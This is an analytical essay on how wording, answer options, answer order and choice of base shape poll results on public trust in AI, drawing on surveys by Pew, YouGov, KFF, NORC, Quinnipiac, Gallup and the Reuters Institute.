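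| What came before the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57% | 22% |
| The letter and its signatories' fears of "profound risks to society and humanity" | 61% | 19% |
| The letter, the fears, and critics' view that it overstated the risks and threatened research with enormous benefits | 60% | 20% |

Some later accounts give the first figure as 58%. Either way, support varied by no more than 4 points, and YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect.

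The experiment was too small to show that the effect was close to zero. YouGov doesn't give the size of each group, but an even split would put about 333 people in each. The standard error of the difference between 57% and 61% is then about 3.8 points, so the 95% interval for the effect of mentioning the letter runs from about −3.5 to 11.5 points, and weighting would widen it. That rules out an effect as large as the one in the Iraq question, but not one the size of the "freedom" effect.

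The earlier questions may also have weakened the comparison. Before the question about the pause, respondents had considered how likely humanity was to die out and how likely various causes, including AI, were to make that happen. Even the group that got no introduction had just been thinking about AI ending the human race, so a sentence about "profound risks" would have added little.

In those earlier questions, 43% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned about the end of the human race in general. When the questionnaire then named possible causes, 66% were that concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and 66% about world war doing so. Anyone concerned that nuclear weapons will end humanity should also be concerned about humanity ending, so at least 23% of respondents gave inconsistent answers. Naming a specific danger evidently made it easier to feel concerned.

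The same wording also produced different results days apart. In a poll of 20,810 adults earlier that month, 69% supported the pause after reading about the letter and its signatories' fears, compared with 61% in the experiment. This 8-point gap is larger than the effect of rewording the question, and about three times its standard error before weighting. The earlier poll took place closer to the letter's release, asked different questions first and included non-citizens, but it is impossible to tell which of these differences mattered.

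Polls by other organisations found less support. Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked a similar question that month, mentioning technology leaders on both sides, and estimated that 51% of adults would support a pause and 25% would oppose one. It suggested that its more neutral wording might explain the lower figure. YouGov's experiment gives little reason to think so, because adding the critics' view lowered support by just 1 point. A more likely reason is that Rethink Priorities offered a neutral answer, which 20% chose. Among people who took a side, 67% supported the pause, still fewer than the 75% in YouGov's balanced version, but the two organisations also recruited their samples differently.

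Changing the policy itself could also affect the answers. In a 2023 poll by YouGov and the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 49% supported a "legally enforced pause" on advanced AI research, according to AI Impacts, which collects research on the future of AI. The open letter proposed a different kind of pause, calling on researchers to stop voluntarily.

### What people read about AI

A survey introduction is usually a sentence or two, but researchers have also tested what happens when people read whole articles before giving their opinions. Hou and colleagues compared human-like and neutral descriptions and found little or no immediate effect. Their finding about alarming articles came from a separate group of 97 people.

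The researchers weighed their evidence using Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 for a change means that the data are ten times as probable if opinion changed as if it didn't. After the alarming articles, the factor was about 147,000 for a more negative view of AI's impact on society, and 37 for lower confidence in safety testing. When the researchers combined the results for language models and recommendation systems, the evidence favoured human-like language making no difference on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other.

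This supports Hou and colleagues' suggestion that people respond more to the substance of a text than to its style. But the language test compared randomly assigned groups, while the result for the alarming articles compares the same 97 people before and after reading. Some may have guessed what the researchers expected and answered accordingly. Only two of the 13 measures clearly changed after people read the articles. The evidence favoured no change on three, including the combined measure of whether AI will replace human workers, and was inconclusive on the other eight, including loss of human control. If several pages on catastrophe don't clearly change opinion on losing control of AI, one sentence about "serious concerns" may not change opinion on a new law much either.

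News about AI could affect trust more directly. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, surveyed 1,491 members of a US probability panel in March and April 2024. Each person read three short news excerpts about advances in language, medicine and romantic relationships, and was randomly assigned to versions in which the advances either involved AI or did not. After each excerpt, people rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed with the statement "I trust this innovation/advance based on the information provided".

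| Subject | AI version | Science version | How much lower trust was for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | What GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 can do | How babies learn language through rhythm | 0.75 standard deviations |
| Medicine | An algorithm that detects cervical cancer in images | mRNA treatment for ovarian cancer | 0.23 |
| Relationships | Companion chatbots such as Replika | Brain chemistry and romantic love | 1.22 |

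These are large differences. On a poll question where opinion was evenly divided, 0.75 standard deviations would be roughly the difference between 65% and 35% expressing trust. Acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements, is unlikely to explain them. Both groups rated the same statement, so acquiescence would raise both averages and largely cancel out of the difference.

But the results don't show that reading about AI makes people trust it less, because every participant read some news, which left no baseline for trust in AI. Nikolova and Angrisani measured how much people trusted one set of advances compared with another, and the two sets differed in more than the presence of AI. Trusting a finding about how babies learn means believing that it is true, while trusting a companion chatbot could mean believing that it works, that it is safe or that it is a good idea. The gap was smallest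 in medicine, where the excerpts were most alike because both described a tool against cancer.

An example in a poll question's introduction can change the result even when it contains no argument. People who have just read about cancer detection would probably have different things in mind when asked about trusting "AI" than people who have just read about romance with Replika.

### Firm and weak opinions

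Wording probably matters most to people who have hardly thought about a subject, because they have few beliefs to recall and so rely more on the wording of the question. Rethink Priorities warned in its survey on pausing AI that questions on complicated, unfamiliar topics might produce "pseudo-opinions" made up on the spot.

Hill and Roberts generally found more acquiescence in China than in the US, perhaps because many of the rumours concerned American politics and were unfamiliar to Chinese respondents. In their American sample, acquiescence was more common among people with less education and those less comfortable with numbers.

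But it was also more common among very conservative and very liberal respondents, who presumably have firmer political opinions than most, and on claims that suited a respondent's own side. A strong general attitude may make people quick to accept a specific claim they know nothing about. Nikolova and Angrisani found no sign that the trust gap between AI and other science depended on how closely people already followed the subject. That evidence is only indirect, since they compared trust in different advances and didn't vary question wording.

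Acquiescence can distort comparisons between groups as well as overall percentages. Hill and Roberts measured belief in the most widely reported fake news stories from the 2016 US election on a scale of 0 to 100, counting "don't know" as 50. People whose politics matched a story's slant scored 15 points higher than others when they could show belief by agreeing with the story, but only 8 points higher when they had to disagree with its opposite. If opinions about AI work the same way, people who dislike the technology will tend to agree that chatbots hide their ignorance, even if they have never used one, and a poll that uses that statement will exaggerate how much they differ from everyone else.

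## Not sure and in between: the options that let people hold back

Someone who has never used a chatbot has no basis for judging whether chatbots admit what they don't know. Regular users can judge only slightly better, because they seldom notice when a warning is missing. For many people, "not sure" would therefore be the accurate answer. If the pollster doesn't offer it, most of them will pick something else, and readers of the results can't tell their guesses from answers based on experience.

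Pollsters have no settled practice for offering a "no opinion" or "not sure" option. Moore (2011), in *Contemporary Issues with Public Policy Polls*, observed that most polls on public policy force a choice, and that pollsters who sometimes allow "no opinion" appear to have no rule for when to do so. Pew Research Center often offers "not sure" in its questions about AI. Pew's Eileen Yam told the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours that this is partly because few people are actively thinking about the subject. On some questions, around a fifth of respondents choose "not sure".

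### Not confident, or not sure

KFF's June 2024 poll is too old to describe current opinion, but it asked the same 2,428 US adults both kinds of question. In *Most Who Use Artificial Intelligence Doubt AI Chatbots Provide Accurate Health Information* (KFF, 2024), Presiado and colleagues report that 5% were very confident and 31% somewhat confident that health information from AI chatbots is accurate. Another 63% were not too confident or not at all confident, which leaves about 1% without an answer. When KFF asked whether AI is doing more to help or to hurt people trying to find accurate health information online, 21% said help, 23% said hurt and 55% were not sure.

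Nearly everyone seemed to have an opinion on AI's accuracy, but most people had none on whether it helps or hurts. One likely reason is that people can answer "not too confident" either because they think chatbots are often wrong or because they have no idea. In the same poll, 63% had never used AI for health information, a figure that KFF (2026) reprints beside its newer results. These people can truthfully say they aren't confident in it without believing anything bad about it.

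At least 40% of adults lacked confidence in chatbots' accuracy but did not think AI was doing more harm than good, even if everyone who said "hurt" was among the 63% who were not confident. At least 18% were both not confident in chatbots' accuracy and not sure whether AI was helping or hurting. KFF replaced "not confident" with "doubt" in its headline, which suggests a firmer opinion than many respondents probably held. Among people who used AI, 56% were not confident in chatbots' accuracy, but more users said AI was helping (30%) than hurting (21%), and 49% were unsure.

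The difference can't be attributed entirely to the missing "not sure" option. Judging whether AI helps or hurts everyone who looks for health information is harder than judging the information itself, and KFF didn't test either question with and without "not sure" on random halves of the sample.

KFF repeated neither question in its May 2026 survey of 2,480 adults. Its closest question was how confident people were that they could tell true from false in health information from AI tools. 56% were very or somewhat confident and 44% were not. Two years earlier, when KFF asked about information from chatbots in general, the result was almost exactly the reverse. The change in wording may explain part of that shift. In both years, respondents could choose only between degrees of confidence, and about 1% gave no answer.

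### Offered and volunteered

People choose "not sure" when it appears on the screen as an option. Pew Research Center offered it on several questions about AI in its February 2026 survey. When asked about AI's impact on society over the next 20 years, 13% chose it, as did 19% when asked about its impact on "you, personally" and 16% when asked whether AI will make personal information more or less secure. On Quinnipiac's trust question, interviewers didn't read out "don't know" as an option, and only 4% volunteered it or declined to answer.

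Those questions are on different subjects, so they are hard to compare. Two questions about jobs are a closer match. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) reports June 2026 results for one that offered "not sure" as an option, and Quinnipiac University asked a similar question by telephone that March.

| Effect of AI on jobs | Pew, "not sure" offered | Quinnipiac, no opinion volunteered |
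|---|---|---|
| Fewer jobs | 71% | 70% |
| More jobs | 5% | 7% |
| Not much difference | 10% | 18% |
| Not sure or no answer | 15% | about 5% |

The share expecting fewer jobs was nearly the same in both polls. In Quinnipiac's, the share without an opinion was about 10 points lower than in Pew's, and the share expecting little difference was 8 points higher. The simplest explanation is that people who would have told Pew they weren't sure told Quinnipiac they expected little difference, the least committal answer available. Pew's poll also differed in specifying the next 20 years and interviewing people mainly online.

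Telephone respondents do volunteer that they don't know when the choice is stark. When Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm in their day-to-day lives, 11% gave no opinion, nearly three times the share on the trust question. Among respondents born between 1928 and 1945, 23% gave no opinion on the military's use of AI for surveillance, compared with 6% of the youngest adults. The trust question probably drew fewer such replies because people who don't know can comfortably choose "only some of the time."

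People rarely skip questions in online polls, even when they are allowed to. In *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, Elkjær and Wlezien (2024) asked 4,810 Americans on the Prolific platform whether they supported or opposed eight policies. Everyone could skip questions, but only a random half could choose "don't know". Those without the "don't know" option skipped 10 of 19,240 questions (0.05%), while those with it chose "don't know" or skipped 15% of the time. A low "no answer" figure in an online poll is therefore not evidence that people had opinions.

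### Invented opinions or saved effort

Survey researchers have long disagreed about whether to offer a "no opinion" option. Those in favour think that without it, people invent an answer on the spot. Those against think it lets people who do have an opinion easily avoid working it out, which is a form of satisficing.

Suppose 60% of adults have a real impression of whether chatbots admit ignorance, and 70% of those people think chatbots don't. The other 40% have no idea. If everyone without an idea chooses "not sure", the result is 42% "don't admit it", 18% "admit it" and 40% "not sure". If the pollster removes "not sure" and those people choose at random, the result is 62% to 38%. Most respondents now say chatbots don't admit ignorance, but the majority is smaller than the 70% among people with a real impression. If three-quarters of the people guessing instead choose "don't admit it" because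 they generally distrust AI, the result is 72% to 28%, slightly more critical than the views of people with a real impression.

Jon Krosnick and colleagues made the influential case against offering "don't know" in 2002, using face-to-face and telephone surveys from around 1990. According to Elkjær and Wlezien, Krosnick's team found that offering the option reduced the number of usable answers without improving the quality of the rest. On this view, many of the 40% in the example do have an impression and would give it with a little encouragement. Other research suggests that some people also choose "don't know" to avoid admitting to an unpopular opinion, for instance on race.

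The two sides predict different effects from removing "don't know". If most people who choose it are saving effort, the balance between support and opposition should stay about the same. If most of them have no opinion, the balance should move towards 50–50, at least when they guess at random.

In Elkjær and Wlezien's experiment, both sides were partly right. Offering "don't know" shifted the balance among people who took a side by about 1 point on average, which could be chance, and by 3 points at most. But in the published totals, it lowered average support for the policies from 67% to 59%, and on three of the eight questions a majority disappeared. On the federal estate tax, 38.5% chose "don't know", compared with roughly 6% to 13% on most other issues.

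Offering "don't know" had the largest effect on people who knew little about politics. Among those who got at most one of five factual questions right, it moved the balance by 10 points on the estate tax and 7 on abortion. On abortion and infrastructure spending, it changed whether the best-informed or the least-informed group looked more supportive. People who could have said "don't know" but gave an opinion were surer of their answers, especially on the estate tax. When the researchers later asked everyone about that tax again with the option switched, one respondent who no longer had "don't know" as a choice wrote to complain, "I did not change from not knowing to knowing".

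Few people have thought about whether chatbots are honest about their limits, so a poll question about it is probably more like one on the estate tax than one on abortion. It is also partly a question of fact, and research cited by Elkjær and Wlezien finds that people who answer "don't know" to factual questions usually don't know. *Some Reflections on “Contemporary Issues with Public Policy Polls”* (Groeneman, 2011) sensibly suggests leaving the option out only when nearly everyone can be expected to hold a view already, which isn't the case here. A pollster worried about lazy answers could still offer "not sure", ask those who chose it which way they lean, and report the two results separately.

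### Who is in the middle

A middle answer, unlike "not sure", is an opinion. Since 2021, Pew has asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally concerned and excited. The last column of the table leaves out the middle group and gives people who were more concerned than excited as a share of everyone who leaned one way.

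| Year | More concerned | Equally | More excited | Concerned, middle left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 67% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 72% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 84% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 82% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 83% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 85% |

For 2026 the calculation is 52/(52 + 9), or 85%. Both 52% and 85% are correct, but the 85% applies only to the 61% of adults who leaned one way, so a headline saying that 85% of Americans are more concerned than excited would be false.

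The big change came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023, in the months after ChatGPT's release, when concern rose by 14 points and the share choosing the middle option fell by 10. Pew Research Center's 2021 question defined AI and called it "artificial intelligence computer programs", but Pew had dropped that wording by December 2022, so the rewording can't explain the jump.

People may choose "equally" for several reasons. Some feel both concern and excitement strongly. Quinnipiac asked about the two separately in March 2026 and found 80% at least somewhat concerned and 35% at least somewhat excited, so at least 15% were both. Others feel neither, and "equally" is the only answer that fits them. Others have no opinion, and Pew didn't offer "not sure" on this question. When Pew offered both a middle answer and "not sure" in February, 31% expected AI's impact on society to be equally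 positive and negative and 13% were not sure. If a similar share had no opinion in June, they could account for up to a third of the 37% in the middle.

People who choose a middle answer may not split the same way as those who take a side. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 39% of Americans think AI does more harm than good, 9% think it does more good than harm and 52% think it does equal amounts of both. Quinnipiac reported no middle answer to its question about good and harm, and got 55% harm, 34% good and 11% no opinion. If the two samples held the same views, Gallup's middle group would have to divide into 16 points for harm, 25 for good and 11 for no opinion. The middle group would then lean towards good, although those who took a side in Gallup's survey chose harm by more than four to one.

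That calculation is rough because Gallup asked about society and Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives. But on Pew's questions, asking people about themselves instead of society raised the positive share by only 7 points, far less than the 25-point gap between Gallup and Quinnipiac. Leaving out the middle option therefore probably makes the public look more one-sided than it is.

A poll on whether AI is honest about its limits would need both a middle answer and "not sure". A middle answer such as "Chatbots admit their limits about half the time" is a definite claim about how chatbots behave, and someone who has no idea should not have to choose it.

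### The order of the answers

People tend to favour the first answer on a screen and the last one they hear on the telephone, so pollsters vary the order between respondents. On Pew Research Center's concerned-or-excited question, some people see "more excited" first and others see "more concerned" first, but "equally" always comes last, according to the survey software instructions that Pew prints above its questions.

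Suppose an answer gains 4 points when it is listed first. "More concerned" might then get 54% from the half who see it first and 50% from the other half, and the published figure would be 52%. Rotating the order prevents either side from gaining an overall advantage, though individuals may still favour the first answer.

Rotating the answer order doesn't correct for order effects on "equally", which is always third. Online respondents may choose it a little less often than they otherwise would, and telephone respondents a little more often. The trend should still be reliable, since Pew's panel was entirely online until mid-2024 and has been mostly online since.

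On longer scales, Pew reverses the order of the answers instead of shuffling them. In the Pew Research Center survey of February 2026, some people saw the answers about AI's impact on society run from "very positive" to "very negative" and others saw the reverse, with "not sure" last in both cases. Shuffling could have put "somewhat negative" next to "very positive" and made the scale hard to follow. Each person then saw the answers about personal impact in the same order as before, so a change of order couldn't create a difference between their two answers.

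### When the direction survives

Although these choices can change a result a lot, more people were negative than positive about AI in all five surveys compared in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Roser, 2026). The surveys, from Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos, all used probability samples but asked about AI in different ways and offered different answers.

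Negative answers outnumbered positive ones by nearly six to one in Pew's survey but by only 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's. Roser points out that when a middle answer is available, many people take it and few choose the positive one. In the Pew and Gallup surveys, only 9% of people in each chose the positive answer.

Removing the middle answer wouldn't have reversed Pew's result. Even if all 37% of the middle group had moved to "more excited", that side would have had 46%, still short of the 52% who were more concerned. Gallup's result could have reversed, because the 52% in the middle plus the 9% who chose good is well above the 39% who chose harm. The evidence that it wouldn't have comes from Quinnipiac, whose respondents still chose harm over good without a middle answer. Agreement between surveys with and without a middle answer is more convincing than agreement among surveys that all use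 the same format.

Roser's title slightly overstates the result, which holds for broad judgements of AI, but more specific questions can produce a different balance. In Quinnipiac's poll, 45% expected AI to do more harm than good in health care and 43% expected more good than harm. AP-NORC found that 46% of adults thought AI would make it easier to understand complicated information and 22% thought it would make it harder. But only 22% thought it would make it easier to know which information about the government is true, while 34% said harder and 43% said neither. Among chatbot users in Pew's February survey, 58% said that using chatbots helps how informed they are and 10% said it hurts.

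None of Roser's five surveys establishes whether the public would call AI honest about its limits, and a general dislike of AI is a poor guide to so specific a question. When many people are unsure, even which answer leads could depend on the options offered. In KFF's 2024 poll, "hurt" led "help" by 2 points, while 55% were not sure. If KFF had made those people choose and 53% of them had picked "help", it would have led instead.

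## Users and non-users, health and news: who is asked, and about what

In NORC's November 2025 poll, 50% of all adults had some or a lot of trust in information from AI. The figure was about 68% among people who use AI and 20% among people who never do. All three percentages come from the same question and interviews. Only the base differs, meaning the group for which the pollster calculates the percentage.

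### How the base changes the result

NORC also asked, "How often do you use AI for personal activities in your everyday life?" The table shows how much each group trusted the information AI provides.

| Personal use of AI | Share of adults | Some or a lot of trust | Not much trust | No trust at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 21% | 80% | 18% | 2% |
| Weekly | 16% | 73% | 25% | 1% |
| Occasional | 26% | 56% | 35% | 12% |
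| Never | 38% | 20% | 37% | 43% |

The figure for all adults is an average of the four groups in which each group counts in proportion to its size. The rounded shares add up to 101, so that is the number to divide by:

(21 × 80 + 16 × 73 + 26 × 56 + 38 × 20) / 101 = 50%

Leaving out the people who never use AI gives the figure for users:

(21 × 80 + 16 × 73 + 26 × 56) / 63 = 68%

A pollster who interviewed only people who use AI at least weekly would get 77%. (The answers of occasional users add up to 103%, so NORC probably misprinted one of them, but an error of three points there would change the figure for users by only about one.)

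Each of these bases is valid for a different purpose. The 68% figure covers people with some experience of AI, while the 50% figure covers the public, including many people whose opinion of AI comes from the news, friends or other people's mistakes. The distinction would matter even more in a poll on candour, which non-users can't judge from experience.

The line between users and non-users is also blurry. NORC groups people by personal use, so "never" includes people who use AI only at work. It probably also includes some people who tried AI, disliked it and gave it up, since the question is about current use.

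### Trust can fall among users without anyone changing their mind

Suppose that 50 of 100 adults use AI, and 40 of those users trust it, as do 10 of the 50 non-users. Trust is 80% among users, 20% among non-users and 50% overall. Then 20 of the non-users start using AI because their employer requires it. Eight of these new users already trusted AI, 12 didn't, and none of them change their minds.

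There are now 70 users, of whom 48 (69%) trust AI, and 30 non-users, of whom 2 (7%) trust it. Trust has fallen in both groups, although nobody has changed their mind and the figure for all adults is still 50%. A pollster who interviewed only users would report a drop of 11 points, and journalists would look for an event to explain it.

This is a practical problem for any trend based on surveys of users, because the group is changing quickly. According to NORC, the share of adults who never use AI in their personal lives fell from 51% in April 2025 to 42% in August and 38% in November. Users can also leave the group. If those who catch a chatbot bluffing tend to give up on it, they will be missing from the next survey of users, and chatbots will look more candid than before.

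A poll of all adults avoids this problem as long as its sample contains the right share of users. The poll's result can then change only when people change their minds or the population changes.

### Does using AI build trust?

NORC concluded that trust and use reinforce each other, and that "familiarity with AI appears to build confidence". The sample included roughly 230 daily users and 410 never-users, so chance can't explain a gap of 60 points. But a single survey can't show whether trust or use came first, and at least three other explanations would fit the results.

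One explanation is that people who already trust AI choose to use it. Another is that people who try AI and find it unreliable stop using it. If 100 people try a chatbot, 60 come away trusting it and half of the other 40 give up, the share of users who trust it rises from 60% to 75% (60 of 80), even though continued use hasn't persuaded anybody. The third is that something else, such as education or income, makes people more likely both to use AI and to trust it.

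In NORC's figures, education and income seem to explain only part of the pattern. Among graduates, 78% used AI in their personal lives and 61% had some or a lot of trust in it, compared with 50% and 41% of people with no more than a high school education. Trust was also higher among people with household incomes of at least $100,000 (58%) than among those with less than $30,000 (35%). These trust gaps of 20 and 23 points are large, but much smaller than the 60-point gap between daily users and never-users.

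The age results fit NORC's explanation less well. Adults aged 60 and over used AI least (50%), but their trust matched the national average (also 50%). Those aged 30 to 44 used it more (65%) and trusted it least (42%). NORC suggests that people in this group are sceptical because they are old enough to have seen technology bubbles burst. This is a guess that the poll didn't test, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that familiarity builds confidence.

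People who don't use chatbots often cite distrust as one reason. In February 2026, Pew surveyed 5,119 adults and gave the 51% who don't use chatbots a list of five possible reasons. *Why don't people use chatbots?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports their answers.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason |
|---|---|---|
| Not interested in using them | 60% | 23% |
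| Concerned about how their personal information will be used | 54% | 24% |
| Don't trust them to give accurate information | 45% | 30% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% |
| Think others will judge them for it | 3% | 11% |

The 45% who called distrust of accuracy a major reason for not using chatbots are about 23% of all adults. Their answers are some evidence that trust affects use, but people could choose several major reasons, and distrust is an easy justification for someone who just isn't interested. The question also doesn't show where the distrust came from, since someone who got a false answer from a chatbot would choose the same reason as someone who had only heard about such errors.

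NORC expects experience with chatbots to build confidence, but most non-users are unlikely to get that experience. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of non-users thought they were not too likely or not at all likely to use a chatbot in the next 12 months, while 5% thought they were extremely or very likely to.

The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, favours the view that trust leads to use. In its global survey, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. The institute argues that getting news from a chatbot is still a deliberate choice, so trust matters more than it does on social media, where people come across news while doing other things. Trust and use were more closely related for chatbots than for social media. The argument is reasonable, but the relationship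 would also be close if people came to trust chatbots after getting good answers from them.

The "users" in the 44% figure are almost certainly people who get news from chatbots, so a headline saying that 44% of chatbot users trust them for news would be wrong. Trust was 20% among everyone, 44% among users and 17% among non-users, which means users made up about (20 − 17)/(44 − 17), or 11%, of the sample. Allowing for rounding, the share could be anywhere from 7% to 15%. That is far too low for everyone who uses a chatbot, but it matches the 10% who use one for news each week.

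Using a chatbot can clearly change how much people trust it. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, learning that an answer was wrong lowered trust about three times as much as learning that it was right raised it. If such effects simply added up, which is a big assumption, using a chatbot would build trust only if people found errors in fewer than about one in four of the answers they checked. People would lose trust in an unreliable chatbot as they used it, provided that they noticed its errors.

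If trust depended only on how often people use AI, it would have risen as use spread. Applying NORC's November trust figures to April's mix of users gives 43%, so trust would have risen 7 points in seven months, to 50%. If instead people who already trusted AI started using it, overall trust would have been 50% throughout. NORC asked about trust only in November, so its data can't show which happened.

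Other polls show different trends. Quinnipiac's trust figure hardly changed between April 2025 and March 2026, even though AI use was spreading. AP-NORC's results fit NORC's explanation better, since fewer adults lacked confidence in AI information in 2026 than in 2024. Internationally, trust seems to have fallen while use grew. Cyprus Mail's *Emerging economies lead the way in AI trust, survey shows* (2025) reports that 58% of respondents in a global study saw AI as untrustworthy, more than in a study from before ChatGPT. These trends could also reflect better models, bad publicity or anything else that changed between polls.

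Asking the same people twice would be more informative. NORC surveys its panel members regularly, so it could compare people who started using AI between two surveys with people who didn't, and see whose trust had changed. It could also check whether those who started were already more trusting. An experiment would be better still. Researchers could offer a free chatbot subscription and some help getting started to a randomly chosen half of a group of non-users, then measure trust in both halves a few months later.

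### News

Trust in AI also depends on what people use it for. In August 2025, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,153 US adults about news. According to its report *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT*, 2% got news from chatbots often, 7% sometimes and 16% rarely. Of those who got news from chatbots, 33% generally found it difficult to determine what is true and what is not in that news, 24% found it easy, and 42% weren't sure.

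The 33% are only about 8% of all adults. Of every 25 people asked this question, 16 got news from chatbots only rarely, which may be why so many weren't sure. "Not sure" is also an odd answer here, because someone who can't say whether it is easy to tell true from false presumably doesn't find it easy. A journalist could therefore argue that 75% don't find it easy, or that 67% don't find it difficult.

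About half of those who got news from chatbots said they at least sometimes saw news there that they thought was inaccurate, including 16% who saw it often or extremely often. Another 22% rarely or never did, and 29% weren't sure. Among those under 30, 59% saw inaccurate news at least sometimes, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over. Yet in NORC's poll, adults under 30 trusted AI information at least as much as those over 60. Young people may see more errors because they use chatbots more, or they may be better at catching them. Noticing errors evidently doesn't stop many people from having "some" trust.

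People's opinion of AI answers can depend on how they get them as well as on the subject. For the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025*, YouGov surveyed about 2,000 people each in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US in June and July 2025. On average, 29% trusted ChatGPT, while 50% trusted the AI-generated answers in search results. This difference does not necessarily mean that people trust AI much more when it comes with a search engine.

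The 29% who trusted ChatGPT are a share of everyone, including people who had never heard of it, while the 50% who trusted AI search answers are a share of the 54% who had seen one in the past week. People who had seen these answers and trusted them were about 27% of everyone, almost the same as the share who trusted ChatGPT. Some people who had not seen one that week may trust them too, so the fairest comparison would be between the 50% and trust in ChatGPT among people who had used it in the past week.

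The same survey gives another reason to doubt that checking sources is a sign of distrust. Among people who trusted AI search answers, 46% always or often clicked through to the sources, compared with 20% of those who distrusted the answers. The Reuters Institute suggests that people may click to learn more, or that they come to trust the answers after seeing that the sources match them.

### Elections

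The best-known result on elections comes from a 2024 AP-NORC and USAFacts poll, which questioned 1,019 adults between 29 July and 8 August, about three months before the presidential election. About four in ten thought the use of AI would make it somewhat or much more difficult to find factual information about the election, 16% thought it would make it easier, and another four in ten thought it would do neither. Both the models and the public's experience of them have changed a lot since then.

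ABC News, which carried an Associated Press story on the poll, described that last group as people who "aren't sure", but expecting no difference is an opinion. Its headline, that most Americans don't trust "AI-powered election information", also went beyond the figures in the article. The two-thirds who weren't confident in AI tools had been asked whether the tools provide reliable and factual information, and the article doesn't say that this question was limited to elections. The question that mentioned the election was about the use of AI in general, which includes fake videos of candidates as well as chatbots' answers. One student told the Associated Press that fake videos and automated accounts worried him more than chatbots did.

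Jim Duggan, the 68-year-old who said AI doesn't produce truth, used ChatGPT almost daily to draft marketing emails but would never have trusted it with a question about the election. In a poll like NORC's, he would count as a daily user, and his answer on trust would depend on whether he was thinking of emails or politics.

### Health

KFF's 2024 poll shows a similar difference between topics. About half of adults trusted chatbots to provide reliable information on practical tasks such as cooking, as Presiado and colleagues report, while 36% were confident that chatbots' health information was accurate.

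NORC instead asked people to compare AI with other sources of health information. It surveyed 1,096 adults from 9 to 13 October 2025, and 27% had used AI for health information at least once. *AI Is Changing How Americans Access Health Information* (Burke-Garcia, 2025) reports that 6% trusted AI more than their own health care provider and another 15% trusted it just as much. One in five trusted it about as much as information from family, friends or employers. Nearly half trusted it at least as much as what they saw on social media.

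Comparisons like these measure how much people trust AI relative to another source, not how much they trust it overall. Someone who thinks social media and AI are equally worthless would truthfully answer "about the same" and be counted in the "nearly half". Only 7% of people who get health information from social media told Pew it was highly accurate, so rating AI as its equal doesn't imply much trust. Likewise, the 21% who trust AI at least as much as their provider may include both enthusiasts for AI and people who have lost faith in their doctor or don't have one.

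NORC's follow-up health survey, *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps*, reports that trust in AI was slightly higher among people without regular access to care, and that use had grown most among adults aged 45 and over and first-time users. People with better access to a doctor have something to compare AI with, and perhaps less reason to think well of it.

People also turn to AI for health advice for reasons that have little to do with trust. In a survey by Gallup and West Health, a health care non-profit, 27% of people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days said they did so because they didn't want to pay for a doctor's visit, 21% because they had no time to make an appointment and 16% because they couldn't get access to a provider. These people may use a chatbot without trusting it much, which is another reason not to infer trust from use.

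Results for different subjects are hard to compare because pollsters seldom ask the same question about each. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Yam, 2026) reports that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful. A third of those who use them for news have difficulty telling what is true. The first question was about helpfulness and the second about telling true from false, so the results don't show whether people find chatbots more truthful about health than about news. To compare subjects, a pollster could ask random groups the same question about medicine, news, elections and cooking. To measure candour, the pollster could ask how often a chatbot says it isn't sure when answering questions on each subject, because a chatbot may routinely add a warning to medical advice but not to a news summary.

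### Comparing countries

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), the largest international study of trust in AI, reports on an online survey in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG. In the survey, 57% of people in emerging economies trusted AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies. The Reuters Institute's 2026 survey shows a similar pattern for news. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* describes a chart on which Nigeria, Kenya, India and South Africa rank comparatively high on trust and use, while the UK, Germany and the US rank lower.

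Part of the 18-point gap may come from higher AI use in emerging economies. In the KPMG and Melbourne study, 80% of people in those economies used AI regularly, compared with 58% in advanced ones. If users and non-users everywhere differed in trust as much as they did in NORC's survey (68% against 20%), the difference in use alone would produce a gap of 0.22 × 48, or about 11 points. This estimate is rough because the two surveys defined both use and trust differently, and it doesn't show whether use leads to trust or the reverse.

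The samples probably exaggerate the gap as well. Online surveys miss more of the population in countries where fewer people have internet access. The people they reach there are likely to be younger, richer and better educated than average, and the KPMG and Melbourne study found higher trust among all three groups. The Reuters Institute warns that online panels also attract people who are unusually well educated and politically active.

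The 39% and 57% trust figures also combine opinions about different kinds of AI. Gillespie and colleagues questioned 48,340 people between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, gave them a definition of AI, and then randomly assigned each person one of four subjects: generative AI, AI in health care, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. Because the figures include opinions of software that screens job applicants, readers can learn little from them about chatbots in particular. The 54% of people the study describes as "wary" of trusting AI include both those who are unwilling to trust it and those who are unsure.

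Translation creates another difficulty. Gillespie and colleagues used back-translation, in which one translator translates a question and another translates it back, so that researchers can compare the result with the original. This catches mistakes, but two words can be correct translations of each other and still differ in meaning. For example, French uses *confiance* for both "trust" and "confidence", which American pollsters ask about separately. A translated word can also carry more weight in one country than in another, as "freedom" did in the experiment by Silber and colleagues.

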